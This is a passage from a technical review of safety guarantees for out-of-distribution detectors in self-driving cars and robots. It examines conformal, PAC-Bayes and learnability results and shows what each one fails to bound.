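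The false alarm rate per trajectory can be much higher than the guaranteed rate per time step. Contreras and colleagues repeated the test with Trajectron++, a much larger forecasting network, on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city drives. They again calibrated for a false alarm rate of 4 percent per time step, but this time flagged a whole trajectory if any step in it exceeded the threshold. The detector flagged 869 of 6,230 ordinary trajectories, or 13.9 percent. A pedestrian who stays in view for a full 20-second scene provides 41 time steps. If the steps were independent, 81 percent of such trajectories would trigger at least one false alarm. Correlation between steps keeps the real figure lower, but the theorem sets no useful limit on it, because adding 4 percent for each of the 41 steps gives more than 100 percent. In the crosswalk simulation, where the detector ran almost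 five times a second, the same 4 percent rate would allow an average of 11 false alarms per minute that a pedestrian was in view.

Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) tested detectors that combine evidence from several inputs in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*. They reused the emergency brake and self-driving car from their 2020 paper, both simulated in CARLA, and added real driving data. One of their conformal detectors uses a variational autoencoder, which can generate new images, to produce several images similar to the current frame, and computes a p-value for each. Another uses a sliding window of frames and scores a frame by its distance from the centre of a sphere into which a network has learned to map familiar images. For the emergency brake, with heavier rain as the novelty, they again report very few false alarms and a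 delay of less than a second.

The conformal theorem covers each individual p-value, provided the frame is exchangeable with the calibration frames. It does not cover an alarm that depends on several p-values. Standard tests for combining p-values assume an exchangeable sequence, and Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that a car's successive inputs violate this assumption because they are correlated in time. They instead use what they call heuristic techniques. The low number of false alarms is therefore an experimental result, and it could change with a different road or frame rate.

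### A detector that flags at random

A detector that ignores the camera and flags 5 percent of frames at random satisfies a conformal guarantee of 5 percent false alarms, because random numbers drawn separately for each frame are exchangeable. It also misses 95 percent of novel inputs. A deterministic detector that computes a checksum of each image file and flags one checksum value in twenty would perform much the same. The false alarm rate and miss rate of such detectors add up to 100 percent, and a detector is informative only if they add up to less.

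If SODA-MPC had flagged 4 percent of checks at random, its theorem would still hold, but it would have accepted about 221 of the 230 checks with a charging pedestrian, whereas the real detector accepted 20. The only evidence that the real detector is better than random comes from those 230 checks, which cover one kind of attack. A detector can also do worse than random flagging and still satisfy the guarantee. If all ten networks extrapolated in the same wrong direction for some new behaviour, their predictions would agree, ρ would be small, and the detector would accept that behaviour every time.

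Random flagging is also a useful benchmark for published detection rates. In the Trajectron++ test, the detector flagged 91.7 percent (211 of 230) of the trajectories that Contreras and colleagues had altered so that the pedestrian ran at the car. Each of these trajectories had 41 time steps, so a detector that flagged 4 percent of steps at random would have caught 81 percent of them. The real detector's main advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms. It flagged 13.9 percent of ordinary trajectories, whereas the random one would have flagged about 81 percent of those that lasted a full scene.

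### Misses among known dangers

A bound on misses needs calibration cases in which an alarm was necessary. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, collect such cases for a system that warns a driver of danger. A simulator or forecasting network predicts how the scene will develop if nobody intervenes. From this prediction the system computes a safety score, such as the distance to the nearest car, with low values meaning danger. The situation counts as unsafe if the true future score f falls below a limit f₀. They call a warning system ε-safe if

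P(warning | f < f₀) ≥ 1 − ε,

which means that its miss rate on unsafe situations is at most ε.

The method applies the conformal ranking argument only to the unsafe cases. Suppose the team has k unsafe cases and sets the detector to warn whenever the predicted safety score is no higher than the highest predicted score among them. The detector then misses a new unsafe case only if its predicted score is higher than all k scores. If the new case is exchangeable with the k cases, this happens with probability 1/(k + 1), so with 19 cases the miss rate is 5 percent.

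More cases also help reduce false alarms. With 39 unsafe cases, the team can ignore the one that looked safest and set the threshold at the second-highest score, which gives a miss rate of 2/40, still 5 percent. Luo and colleagues prove that with k unsafe cases and a setting ε, their algorithm has a miss rate of at most ε + 1/(k + 1). The second term is there because the number of cases is finite.

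The team could reduce the miss rate below 1/(k + 1), but only by adding alarms unrelated to the score. Luo and colleagues prove that a system that uses only the ranking of the scores, and that guarantees a miss rate of ε for every distribution, has a false alarm rate of at least 1 − (k + 1)ε. To be useful, the system must stay silent for at least one rank. Suppose it stays silent there with probability γ. An unsafe case holds that rank with probability 1/(k + 1), so the miss rate is at least γ/(k + 1), while safe situations trigger an alarm at least 1 − γ of the time. With 19 unsafe cases and a target miss rate of 1 percent, the false alarm rate would be at least 80 percent. Luo and colleagues conjecture that the limit also holds for systems that use the actual values of the scores.

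A detector that flags 5 percent of situations at random cannot meet a guarantee that limits misses to about 5 percent. A random score can meet it only with a threshold that flags about 95 percent of all situations, and the team will notice such constant alarms on an ordinary test drive. This is an advantage over a false alarm guarantee, under which a useless score leads to misses that the team may not discover until the car meets something new.

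Luo and colleagues tested the method on two collections of real drives, nuScenes and one from Lyft, using forecasts from Trajectron++. Their distance measure treated cars ahead as closer than cars to the side. The observed miss rates stayed within the bound, and the false alarm rate was below 1 percent in many setups. Most experiments had only about 50 unsafe cases.

The conformal method needs fewer cases than the previous calculations because its bound applies to the average miss rate over calibration sets. With 30 unsafe cases, that bound is 1/31, or 3.2 percent, whereas a fixed warning system that catches all 30 has a 95 percent upper bound of 9.5 percent on its miss rate. If the k unsafe calibration cases are independent and there are no ties, the probability that a particular system has a miss rate above ε is (1 − ε)ᵏ. For k = 19 and ε = 5 percent, this is 38 percent.

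An exact calculation shows that the team would need 59 unsafe cases to be 95 percent confident that the miss rate is at most 5 percent. Luo and colleagues say that many more cases are needed, a number proportional to 1/ε², because they use Hoeffding's inequality, which would require about 600 here. Compared with the exact figure, conformal prediction needs about a third as many cases in this example.

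They argue that the average is good enough for an individual driver, who will seldom face more than one collision, but less reassuring for a company with a large fleet. They attribute this to correlated situations on the road. But the problem remains even if every situation is independent, because a manufacturer would normally install the same threshold in every car. If its 19 cases were unlucky, the whole fleet has the higher miss rate.

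A miss rate is also not the failure rate among accepted inputs, although the team can convert one into the other if it knows how common danger is. If u is the share of situations that are unsafe,

P(unsafe | no warning) = P(no warning | unsafe) · u / P(no warning).

If a detector misses 5 percent of unsafe situations and gives false alarms in 1 percent of safe ones, and one situation in a thousand is unsafe, then about 1 in 20,000 situations without a warning is unsafe. If unsafe situations become ten times as common, for instance because the car has moved to a busier city, the figure rises to about 1 in 2,000. The detector still meets its guarantee, because calibrating it on unsafe situations does not measure how common they are.

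The bound also covers only dangers like those in the calibration set, so a bound computed from 19 near-collisions between cars holds only for near-collisions between cars. In the earlier example, the perception network labels a dog as road. The forecast then contains no dog, so the predicted distance to the nearest road user is large and the system gives no warning. If a tenth of the unsafe situations on the road are of this kind and the system misses all of them, its overall miss rate rises from 5 to 14.5 percent.

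Luo and colleagues suggest collecting a new calibration set if conditions change, which they consider practical because the method needs so few cases. This is reasonable when "unsafe" means that another car came within a certain distance, which happens often and usually without harm, but much less reasonable when it means a crash. In either case, the team has to know that a new danger exists before it can collect examples of it.

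### Evidence from the robot's own failures

A detector can also monitor the robot's performance instead of its inputs. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) first proves that a robot's policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions, will do well on average in environments like those in training. An environment might be a room full of obstacles or an object to pick up, and the robot receives a cost between 0 and 1 for each. If the policy does much worse in new environments, this is evidence that the distribution has changed.

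The method counts a new distribution D′ as out-of-distribution only if the policy's expected cost is higher there than on the training distribution D. A room with different lighting is therefore in-distribution if the robot flies through it just as well. This differs from the usual definition but suits a safety argument better.

The bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct" and describes bounds that hold with a chosen confidence over the random training data. The designers choose a distribution P₀ over policies before seeing the training environments, and training turns it into another distribution, P. They then draw a single policy π from P. With probability at least 1 − δ,

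C_D(π) ≤ C_S(π) + √R, where R = [D₂(P‖P₀) + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)] / (2m).

Here C_D(π) is the expected cost on the training distribution, C_S(π) is the average cost in the m training environments, and D₂ is the Rényi divergence, which grows as training moves P further from P₀. The bound is therefore looser for a policy fitted closely to its training examples. Subtracting √R instead of adding it gives a lower bound on the expected cost. The survey *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) reports that conformal methods need much less data than PAC-Bayes for predicting failures in vision-based robot control. The PAC-Bayes bound is used differently here, to certify the policy's average performance and to provide a baseline for the detector.

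Suppose the robot then works in n new environments and has an average cost of C_new. The detector declares them out-of-distribution if

C_new > U + √(ln(1/δ′) / (2n)),

where U is the upper bound on the training cost. If the expected cost has not risen, this can happen only if U was too low, which has a probability of at most δ, or if the robot had an unusually bad run, which has a probability of at most δ′. The false alarm rate is therefore at most δ + δ′.

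To limit the other error, the detector uses the lower bound L. It labels the environments "within distribution" if C_new is below L by at least a margin of the same kind. By the same reasoning, the probability that it applies this label wrongly is limited. Otherwise, it labels them "unknown".

Farid and colleagues call the second bound a guarantee on the false negative rate, but it does not limit the miss rate in the sense used so far. If a new environment raises the cost and the detector answers "unknown", there is no alarm, but this does not count as an error. A detector that always answered "unknown" would therefore satisfy both bounds. The guarantee becomes useful for safety if the robot treats "unknown" as an alarm and continues normally only after a "within distribution" verdict, but it may have to wait a long time for that verdict.

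The grasping experiment shows how long a "within distribution" verdict can take. Farid and colleagues trained a robot arm on 500 simulated mugs, with a cost of 0 for a successful grasp and 1 for a failure, and report an upper bound U of 0.1 on the failure rate at δ = 0.01. (The formula above gives at least 0.14 for 500 mugs, even if no grasp fails and P equals P₀, so they presumably used a tighter version.) Because L cannot exceed U, the margin must shrink to 0.1 or less before the verdict is possible. With δ′ = 0.04, this takes at least 161 grasps without a failure. A better policy needs even more because its L is closer to zero, and the verdict is impossible if L is zero or negative.

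Raising an alarm takes far fewer trials, but the robot has to fail first. After a single grasp, the margin √(ln(1/0.04)/2) is 1.27. The cost cannot exceed 1, so even a failed grasp cannot trigger an alarm on its own. The detector needs at least two failures in two grasps, four in five, or six in ten. When Farid and colleagues replaced the mugs with bowls, the detector raised an alarm after four bowls in simulation and three with a real arm.

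Changing the settings does not remove this limit. The designers could get an alarm after a single failure if they accepted a bound of about 21 percent on the false alarm rate, but the alarm would still come after the failure. The detector relies on outcomes that have already happened, so it can protect later bowls, and perhaps the rest of a fleet if the robots share their results, but not the first bowl. A dropped bowl is a small loss, but a car's first novel encounter may be with a child in an unfamiliar costume. Farid and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest that future detectors use predicted outcomes, though a prediction made in a novel situation may itself be wrong.

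The theorem also assumes a batch of independent environments whose size is fixed beforehand. The bound does not cover a robot that checks after every trial and stops at the first alarm, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. Farid and colleagues leave environments that arrive one at a time for future work.

Their experiments with a small drone show the benefit of monitoring cost. The drone's cost rises as it gets closer to an obstacle, so a near miss also counts as evidence. In one simulated test, they rearranged the obstacles in a way that left the expected cost almost unchanged. Softmax confidence flagged every batch of ten such environments and a related score flagged 98.6 percent, while the cost-based detector flagged 0.1 percent. The cost-based detector also detected wind of about 5 metres a second from a fan in a test with a real drone. The drone's depth images do not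 show wind, so no score computed from them could have detected it.

But in another test with the real drone, with smaller gaps between the obstacles, ten flights were not enough to trigger an alarm, because the confidence that costs had risen reached only about 81 percent and an alarm required 95 percent.

### Certifying a detector with its own samples

In *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection*, Prashant and Easwaran try to bound the miss rate directly. With confidence 1 − δ, their detector should mistake OOD inputs for in-distribution ones with probability below ε. If such a bound held for OOD inputs in general, it would fill the gap that the other theorems leave.

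Their detector uses a variational autoencoder whose codes roughly follow a known distribution, a 16-dimensional Gaussian. A new image counts as familiar if its code lies where the codes of calibration images are dense. They trained the autoencoder on 1,600 images of one stretch of road in CARLA, in dry and bright conditions, and used 200 of the same images for calibration. They set the threshold at the fifth-lowest density among those 200. Images taken in rain, in darkness or on other stretches of road counted as OOD.

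To compute the bound, they draw N codes from the autoencoder's own distribution and count the number r that the detector flags. The bound is

ε = [q + ln(1/δ) + √(ln²(1/δ) + 2q ln(1/δ))] / N, with q = (1 − β)r,

where β = 0.0275 is the significance level of the calibration. In one run with N = 100,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the detector flagged 4,301 samples and the reported bound was 4.57 percent.

These samples represent familiar data, so r/N is an estimate of the false alarm rate. No image with rain or darkness enters the calculation. Prashant and Easwaran explain that sampling from the distribution of OOD data is infeasible, and they reformulate the problem to avoid it. In doing so they move between three different probabilities:

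- P(accepted | OOD), the miss rate that they set out to bound
- P(OOD | accepted), which appears in their formal statement and also depends on how common OOD inputs are
- P(flagged | familiar), which their algorithm measures

A bound on the last of these implies nothing about the other two. A detector that flagged 4.3 percent of codes at random would get practically the same certificate. One that never raised an alarm would miss every OOD input but get a better certificate, because its r would be zero and the formula would give 2 ln(1/δ)/N, which is less than 0.03 percent.

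The result has problems even as a bound on false alarms. The factor 1 − β reduces the count on the grounds that some flagged samples are really familiar, and with enough samples it pushes the bound below the observed rate. For the run with a million samples, the formula gives 4.31 percent, although the detector flagged 4.32 percent. (Prashant and Easwaran report 4.33 percent.) Without the factor, the bound would apply to codes that the autoencoder generates, which may differ from the codes of real images. The threshold should flag about 2.5 percent of familiar images, yet the detector flagged over 4 percent of the generated codes. This may be because the autoencoder's distribution doesn't match the real one, or because the images used in both training and calibration have unusually typical codes.

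Their validation has the same limitation, because the observed rate is again the share of generated samples that the detector flagged. They ran 500 trials at each of four confidence levels, and the share of trials in which the observed rate exceeded the bound was always below δ. For δ = 0.10, for example, it was 0.8 percent. To estimate a miss rate, they needed to run the detector on their images of rain, darkness and other roads and count the ones it accepted. That would have given a valid bound on the miss rate for those three changes in the simulator.

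### The guarantees side by side

None of these theorems directly bounds the failure rate among accepted inputs. Luo and colleagues' theorem comes closest, because a team that also knows how often danger occurs can use it to calculate that rate for the kinds of danger in its calibration set.

| Guarantee | What it bounds | Over which data | What it leaves unbounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contreras and colleagues | False alarms per time step | Time steps exchangeable with the calibration steps | Misses; false alarms per trajectory or per minute |
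| Cai and Koutsoukos | False alarms for a single p-value | Frames exchangeable with the calibration frames | Misses; false alarms when several p-values are combined |
| Luo and colleagues | Misses, on average over calibration sets | Unsafe situations exchangeable with the k known ones | Misses on new kinds of danger; false alarms |
| Farid and colleagues, alarm | Alarms when the expected cost has not risen | A batch of n independent environments | Harm before the alarm; shifts that trigger no alarm |
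| Farid and colleagues, "within distribution" | Wrong verdicts that nothing has become worse | A batch of n independent environments | Harmful shifts with the verdict "unknown" |
| Prashant and Easwaran | False alarms, if the factor 1 − β is left out | Codes drawn from the autoencoder's own distribution | Misses on all OOD inputs |

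## Whether misses on unknown inputs can be bounded

The second premise is that the detector flags enough novel inputs. A team cannot measure the miss rate on kinds of input it has never collected, so it needs a theorem to bound that rate. Any useful theorem has to restrict what novel inputs can look like.

### The worst case without restrictions

Suppose a detector accepts every image in some region A. If all novel inputs fall in A, the detector misses them all, so its miss rate is 1.

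Adding randomness hardly improves this. Let a(x) be the probability that the detector accepts x. Novel inputs could concentrate where a(x) is highest, so the worst-case miss rate is the maximum of a(x). A maximum is at least as large as an average, and the average of a(x) over familiar inputs is one minus the false alarm rate. Therefore

worst-case miss rate ≥ 1 − false alarm rate.

In the worst case, a detector with a false alarm rate of 5 percent misses at least 95 percent of unknown inputs. Flagging 5 percent of inputs at random misses exactly 95 percent, so no detector with the same false alarm rate has a better worst case than random flagging.

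The argument places no restrictions on novel inputs, so they can include images that also occur in ordinary driving, which nobody would expect a detector to flag. Theorists have therefore asked which restrictions make detection possible.

### A definition of learnable detection

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, consider pairs of distributions, one for familiar inputs and one for novel inputs. They call each pair a domain, and the set of all pairs that might occur a domain space. The training data come only from the familiar distribution. If a share α of the inputs in operation is novel, the risk of a detector h is

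R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h).

For a detector that only separates familiar from novel inputs, R_in is the false alarm rate and R_out is the miss rate. Fang and colleagues also count wrong labels on familiar inputs in R_in. Detection is learnable if some training algorithm gets close to the lowest risk that its class of detectors allows. The expected gap after n training inputs must be at most ε(n), which shrinks to zero as n grows and is the same for every domain in the space. Because nobody knows α in advance, Fang and colleagues mostly require this for every value of α.

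They prove that learning is then possible only if every domain satisfies

min R_α = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out,

where each minimum is over the class of detectors. (Strictly, these are infima.) This means that one detector must come arbitrarily close to the lowest false alarm rate and the lowest miss rate at the same time. Familiar data carry no information about α, so the algorithm has to produce the same detector whether novel inputs are rare or common, and that detector has to be nearly optimal in both cases.

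The condition fails when the distributions of familiar and novel inputs overlap. At 100 metres, a dog and a windblown plastic bag may produce the same smudge of a few pixels. Suppose the training data contain bags but no dogs, and the smudge appears in 1 percent of familiar frames and 20 percent of novel ones. If half of all frames are novel, accepting smudges adds 10 percentage points to the risk, while flagging them adds 0.5. If only 1 percent are novel, accepting them adds 0.2 points and flagging them adds 0.99. Flagging is the better choice when α, the share of novel frames, is above about 4.8 percent, but engineers cannot tell from familiar data whether the car will operate above or below that value.

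Fang and colleagues conclude that out-of-distribution detection is not learnable in the space of all domains for any hypothesis class that contains more than one way to divide inputs into familiar and novel. They prove a similar result for AUROC.

The overlap result is less serious for a safety engineer than it sounds. Learnability requires the best balance between misses and false alarms, but a team that worries mainly about misses can flag every smudge and accept another 1 percent of false alarms. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, also note that some spaces with overlap become learnable if α is known.

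### Why separate distributions are not enough

A distribution's support is the region where its inputs occur. If the supports of the familiar and unknown distributions do not overlap, a detector that accepts every input in the familiar support and rejects all others is perfect. The team still has to find the edge of that support from a finite sample.

Fang and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general for detectors with finite VC dimension, which includes most neural networks of fixed size. If familiar and novel inputs never overlap, the networks they study can learn in every such domain only when the number of possible inputs is finite. A detector can then memorise its training data and flag everything else. It never accepts a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data covers more of the familiar inputs. This doesn't help in practice with a camera, because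 there are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images even at 28 by 28 pixels.

Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of learning. In uniform learning, one sample size is enough for every domain in the space. In non-uniform learning, the algorithm can keep collecting data for as long as the particular distribution requires, provided it eventually stops. They prove that neither kind is possible under the assumption of separate supports, even with no limit on the class of detectors.

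The proof uses single numbers as inputs. In one domain, familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In another, a tiny gap in this interval contains no familiar inputs, and every novel input is the same number y inside the gap. If the gap is small enough, the training data will almost certainly look the same in both domains.

Suppose an algorithm has a risk of at most λ in every domain. In the domain with the gap, it can accept y with probability at most about λ/α. Since y could be any number in the interval, the algorithm must flag an average of at least 1 − λ/α of the whole interval. In the domain without a gap, all of these are false alarms, so

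λ ≥ (1 − α)(1 − λ/α), which gives λ ≥ α(1 − α).

If 1 percent of inputs are novel, the risk is at least 0.0099 in some domain, compared with 0.01 for a detector that never raises an alarm. An algorithm that must work for every domain with separate supports can therefore guarantee almost no improvement over having no detector. The example also disproves an earlier conjecture by Fang and colleagues, because a class of detectors with a VC dimension of only 1 contains the perfect detector for each of the example's domains.

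Garov and Chaudhuri also prove a no-free-lunch theorem, which can be illustrated with 3,000 kinds of scene. Any 2,000 of them could be the familiar kinds, which are equally common, and the other 1,000 are novel. A sample of 1,000 training frames shows at most 1,000 familiar kinds, so at least 1,000 familiar kinds remain unseen, and the data provide no way to tell them from the novel ones. A detector that flags every kind it has not seen raises false alarms on at least half of the familiar inputs, while one that accepts everything misses all novel inputs.

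The general lower bound on the risk is the smaller of α and (1 − α)/2. It applies to uniform learning whenever the possible domains allow arbitrarily large sets to be divided in any way and probability can be distributed freely within the supports. More data does not lower this bound, because for every sample size there is a larger set of scenes on which it still holds.

### Restrictions that make learning possible

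Garov and Chaudhuri propose a general recipe for a cautious detector, which accepts an input only if no domain consistent with the training data could produce it as a novel input. The miss rate is then zero, but it remains to be shown whether the false alarm rate falls as the data grow. The detectors below follow this recipe or relax it slightly.

| Restriction | What the detector accepts | What they prove |
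|---|---|---|
| Every novel input is farther than τ from every familiar one | Inputs within τ of a training input | Non-uniform learning; uniform if the familiar support has a known maximum diameter |
| Separate supports, and the density of novel inputs changes smoothly | Small cubes that contain a training input | The same |
| Separate supports, and the density of familiar inputs changes smoothly | Small cubes that contain enough training inputs | The same |
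| Separate supports, and familiar inputs have a density and fill a convex region | The convex hull of the training inputs | Non-uniform learning only |

In the first case, the false alarm rate falls because the balls around the training inputs gradually cover the familiar region. If this region has diameter at most R in d dimensions, the proof divides it into at most M = (2√d · R/τ)ᵈ cubes. With probability 1 − δ, the false alarm rate is at most ε after about (M/ε) ln(M/δ) training inputs. (The paper writes ε instead of δ in the logarithm, apparently by mistake.) For R/τ = 10, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 770,000 inputs in two dimensions. In 16 dimensions, the size of the autoencoder code in Prashant and Easwaran's experiment, M alone is about 3 × 10³⁰. Fewer inputs may be enough, and familiar images probably occupy a small part of the space, but the theorem doesn't give a smaller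 number for them.

Smoothness (Hölder continuity) has a similar effect to distance. If the density of novel inputs is zero at every familiar input and rises only gradually from there, few novel inputs lie close to a familiar one. The detector may still miss some, but the team can make the miss rate as small as it likes by using smaller cubes and more data.

Convexity means that every point on a straight line between two familiar inputs is also familiar. This assumption is reasonable for a list of temperatures and speeds, but not for images, because the midpoint between two street scenes looks like a double exposure. Even where convexity holds, no single sample size is enough for every distribution of familiar inputs in two or more dimensions. For example, if nearly all familiar inputs lie close to the edge of a disc, a polygon through the training inputs can leave most familiar inputs outside.

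Fang and colleagues also consider a restriction that prevents novel inputs from concentrating in a small region. They assume that an equal mixture of the familiar and novel distributions has a density between 1/b and b relative to some fixed measure μ. A region A then contains at most a share 2bμ(A) of the novel inputs. With b = 5 and a total measure of 1, for example, a region of measure 0.01 contains at most 10 percent of them. Under this assumption, detection is learnable if μ has a finite total and the class of detectors has limited complexity and includes a perfect detector for each domain. But real novel inputs do concentrate. Images with a dog in the road occupy a tiny part of the space of all pixel arrays, so b would have to be enormous unless μ already reflected which images occur in practice.

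The team cannot estimate τ, b and the smoothness constant for novel inputs from familiar data, because they all describe inputs it has not seen. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data happen to have helpful properties and because no adversary chooses the domain. They concede that their positive results do not yet fully explain this success.

### Why an exact density does not settle the matter

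A natural response is to use a density score and make its estimate as accurate as possible. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that this can fail even if the density is exactly right. A density is probability per unit of length or volume, so it depends on the coordinates. If z = f(x) for an invertible function f of one variable, then

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|.

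Stretching part of the axis lowers the density there, and compressing it raises the density, although the inputs themselves have not changed.

Suppose a car measures the distance x to the nearest object, which always lies between 5 and 50 metres. The density of x is 1/(x ln 10), so it is ten times as high at 5 metres as at 50. A detector that flags the 5 percent of inputs with the lowest density flags objects beyond 44.6 metres. If the software instead stores 1/x, which is proportional to what a stereo camera measures, the density becomes x/ln 10, which is ten times as high at 50 metres as at 5. The same rule then flags objects closer than 5.6 metres. If the software stores ln x, the density is constant and the rule cannot rank the inputs.

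The first two detectors use exact densities of the same data, and each has a false alarm rate of 5 percent, but they never flag the same input.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that such reversals are possible in general. For essentially any continuous positive score, a change of coordinates that alters only one coordinate can make the density equal to that score. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Learned features are coordinates too, so estimating the density of a network's features does not avoid the problem.

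They also construct an example with coloured pixels. About 99.9 percent of the pixels are nearly black and 0.1 percent are white, but the black ones are spread over a thousand times as much colour space. Both groups therefore have the same density. A density detector treats them alike, and flags only a still rarer shade of dark grey that a person would hardly notice. (These shares fit the densities in the paper, whose stated formula for the share of white pixels seems to contain a misprint.)

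Dividing the density by that of a background distribution removes the dependence on coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. To choose the background, the team has to specify how it expects novel inputs to be distributed. A team that uses an ordinary density score makes such an assumption implicitly, because the score is equivalent to a ratio with a uniform background. In the distance example, the team assumes that novel objects are spread evenly over distance if it stores x, or over inverse distance if it stores 1/x.

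The argument assumes that the familiar density is positive everywhere. If novel inputs lay outside the familiar support, an exact density would be zero there in any coordinates and would detect them all. Le Lan and Dinh cite a paper by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath that assumes novel inputs do lie outside the support and attributes the observed failures to errors in estimating the density. They reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise on the images makes the density positive everywhere. In either case, the team does not have the exact density, and the impossibility result for separate supports still applies to any method that estimates the density from a finite sample.

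### Certificates around given novel inputs

A more modest guarantee starts from novel images that the team already has. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2022) certify that a classifier's confidence stays low for every image whose pixel values are all within 0.01 of those in a given novel image, on a scale from 0 to 1.

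Their system, ProoD, combines an ordinary classifier with K classes and a small second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability q(x) that an input is familiar. The output for class y is

p(y | x) = q(x) · p_class(y | x) + (1 − q(x)) / K.

Since p_class is at most 1, the confidence is at most 1/K + q(x)(K − 1)/K. If K = 10 and q is at most 0.2 throughout the neighbourhood, the confidence there is at most 0.28, regardless of the classifier's output.

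To bound q, they replace each pixel value with an interval and pass the intervals through the discriminator layer by layer. For example, if a unit computes 2u − 3v, with u between 0.49 and 0.51 and v between 0.29 and 0.31, its output lies between 0.05 and 0.15. They train the discriminator on familiar images and a large collection of other images, using the training to keep the upper bound on q low for the other images.

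In one experiment, the familiar images showed ten kinds of object and the novel ones showed house numbers. ProoD had an AUROC of 0.983 on unaltered images. When an adversary could alter each novel image within the limit, its guaranteed AUROC was 0.533, only slightly better than chance. A standard detector trained with the same extra images fell from 0.973 to 0.000 under attack. With larger photographs of animals as familiar images and cars as novel ones, ProoD's AUROC was 0.999 without alterations and at least 0.657 with them. The certificates barely reduced classification accuracy.

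*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) describes certificates that work for any classifier. They are based on randomised smoothing, which combines a network's outputs over many noisy copies of an input. The certificates hold for changes to an image up to a certain overall size, rather than a certain size per pixel. Under this limit, even standard detectors have guaranteed AUROCs above zero.

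A car needs a miss rate at a fixed threshold, which an AUROC does not provide. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that no current method, including theirs, gives a non-trivial bound on the share of altered novel images that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95 percent of familiar ones. Their guarantee is also an average over the novel images in the test. They do not use the worst case over all novel images because a single one with high confidence would bring the AUROC close to zero.

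The certified neighbourhoods are also very small. If a dog in an image moves one pixel to the left, the pixels along its outline change by far more than 0.01, so a certificate for the first image does not cover the second. Covering every possible colour image of 32 by 32 pixels would take 50³⁰⁷² such neighbourhoods. ProoD's confidence is also guaranteed to fall towards 1/K as pixel values grow without limit, far from all training data, but a camera's pixel values have a maximum, so its images never get that far.

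### Restrictions that an engineer could defend

A minimum distance τ between familiar and novel images is hard to defend for objects on a road. As a dog moves away from the car, it covers fewer pixels, and the image approaches that of an empty road. An engineer could restrict the claim to objects that the car might soon hit. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, any object half a metre tall is 12.5 pixels high at 40 metres. But size and distance don't determine contrast, and a dark dog at night may differ from the asphalt by less than the camera's noise.

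That noise does not justify the smoothness restriction, even though it smooths the densities of both familiar and novel images. Gaussian noise has no maximum, so it also makes the supports of these densities overlap, and the smoothness theorems require them to be separate. The smoothness constant would also be useless, because with a standard deviation of 0.01 for each pixel value, the highest possible density grows by a factor of about 40 with every additional value in the image.

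A bound on misses is much easier to defend for a limited range of sensor degradation. The camera's design limits its exposure time, tests can establish how far its focus drifts, and a separate sensor can measure how much light the lens still transmits. Suppose these three quantities describe the degradation, and a team divides the range in which it wants an alarm into 20 steps for each, giving 8,000 settings. The team then simulates every setting on each of 234 independent street scenes and runs the detector on the resulting 1.9 million images. If the detector flags all of them, the team can be 95 percent confident that the miss rate is at most 5 percent at every one of the 8,000 settings.

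The bound extends to intermediate settings only if the score cannot fall below the threshold between neighbouring steps, which the interval method might verify. The bound also depends on a realistic simulation and a complete list of degradations. Dirt on a lens can take any shape, for instance, so three numbers cannot describe it. None of the settings puts a new object on the road, so the test does not bound the miss rate for new objects such as dogs.

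## How detectors pass novel inputs without an alarm

No theorem limits how many unknown objects a detector will miss, so the evidence for the second premise has to come from experiments. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that detectors miss novel inputs because the common scores measure something other than novelty. A feature score measures how far an input's features are from those of the training images, and a confidence score measures how unsure the network is about which known class to choose. Novel inputs often produce unusual features or low-confidence answers, which is why these detectors work at all, but nothing in the training guarantees this.

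### Features that training never separated

Training does little to make a classifier keep information that doesn't help it tell its classes apart, because each training step changes the weights to reduce errors on the known labels. If the shape of an animal's muzzle does not affect those errors, the network may not learn to represent it. Two animals that differ mainly in their muzzles can then end up with almost the same features, and any score computed from those features will be about the same for both.

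Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, which they trained on tiny photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95 percent of new pictures of these classes correctly. They then tested it on pictures of dogs. Telling cats from airplanes and trucks requires little more than recognizing an animal, and the network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the three familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. A different threshold would not help, because the dogs and the familiar pictures have nearly the same scores.

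They looked for the same problem in four larger classifiers, two ResNets and two vision transformers (a newer type of network), all trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The novel images came from ImageNet-OOD (objects outside the 1,000 classes), Textures (close-ups of surfaces) and iNaturalist (plants and animals). For each network and collection, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both familiar and novel features, which no ordinary detector has. On held-out images from the harder collections, even the oracle could not cleanly separate novel images from familiar ones.

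The oracle's remaining error, 1 − AUROC, is best read as an estimate of how much information these networks discard, and the airplane, cat and truck experiment is the clearest case. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible for any feature-based method, which is too strong because the oracle is a linear classifier and can only draw a flat boundary. If the novel features lay in a shell around the familiar ones, no flat boundary would separate them, but a distance score would do so perfectly. The oracle also uses only the network's last set of features, whereas Lee and colleagues improved their detector by combining several layers.

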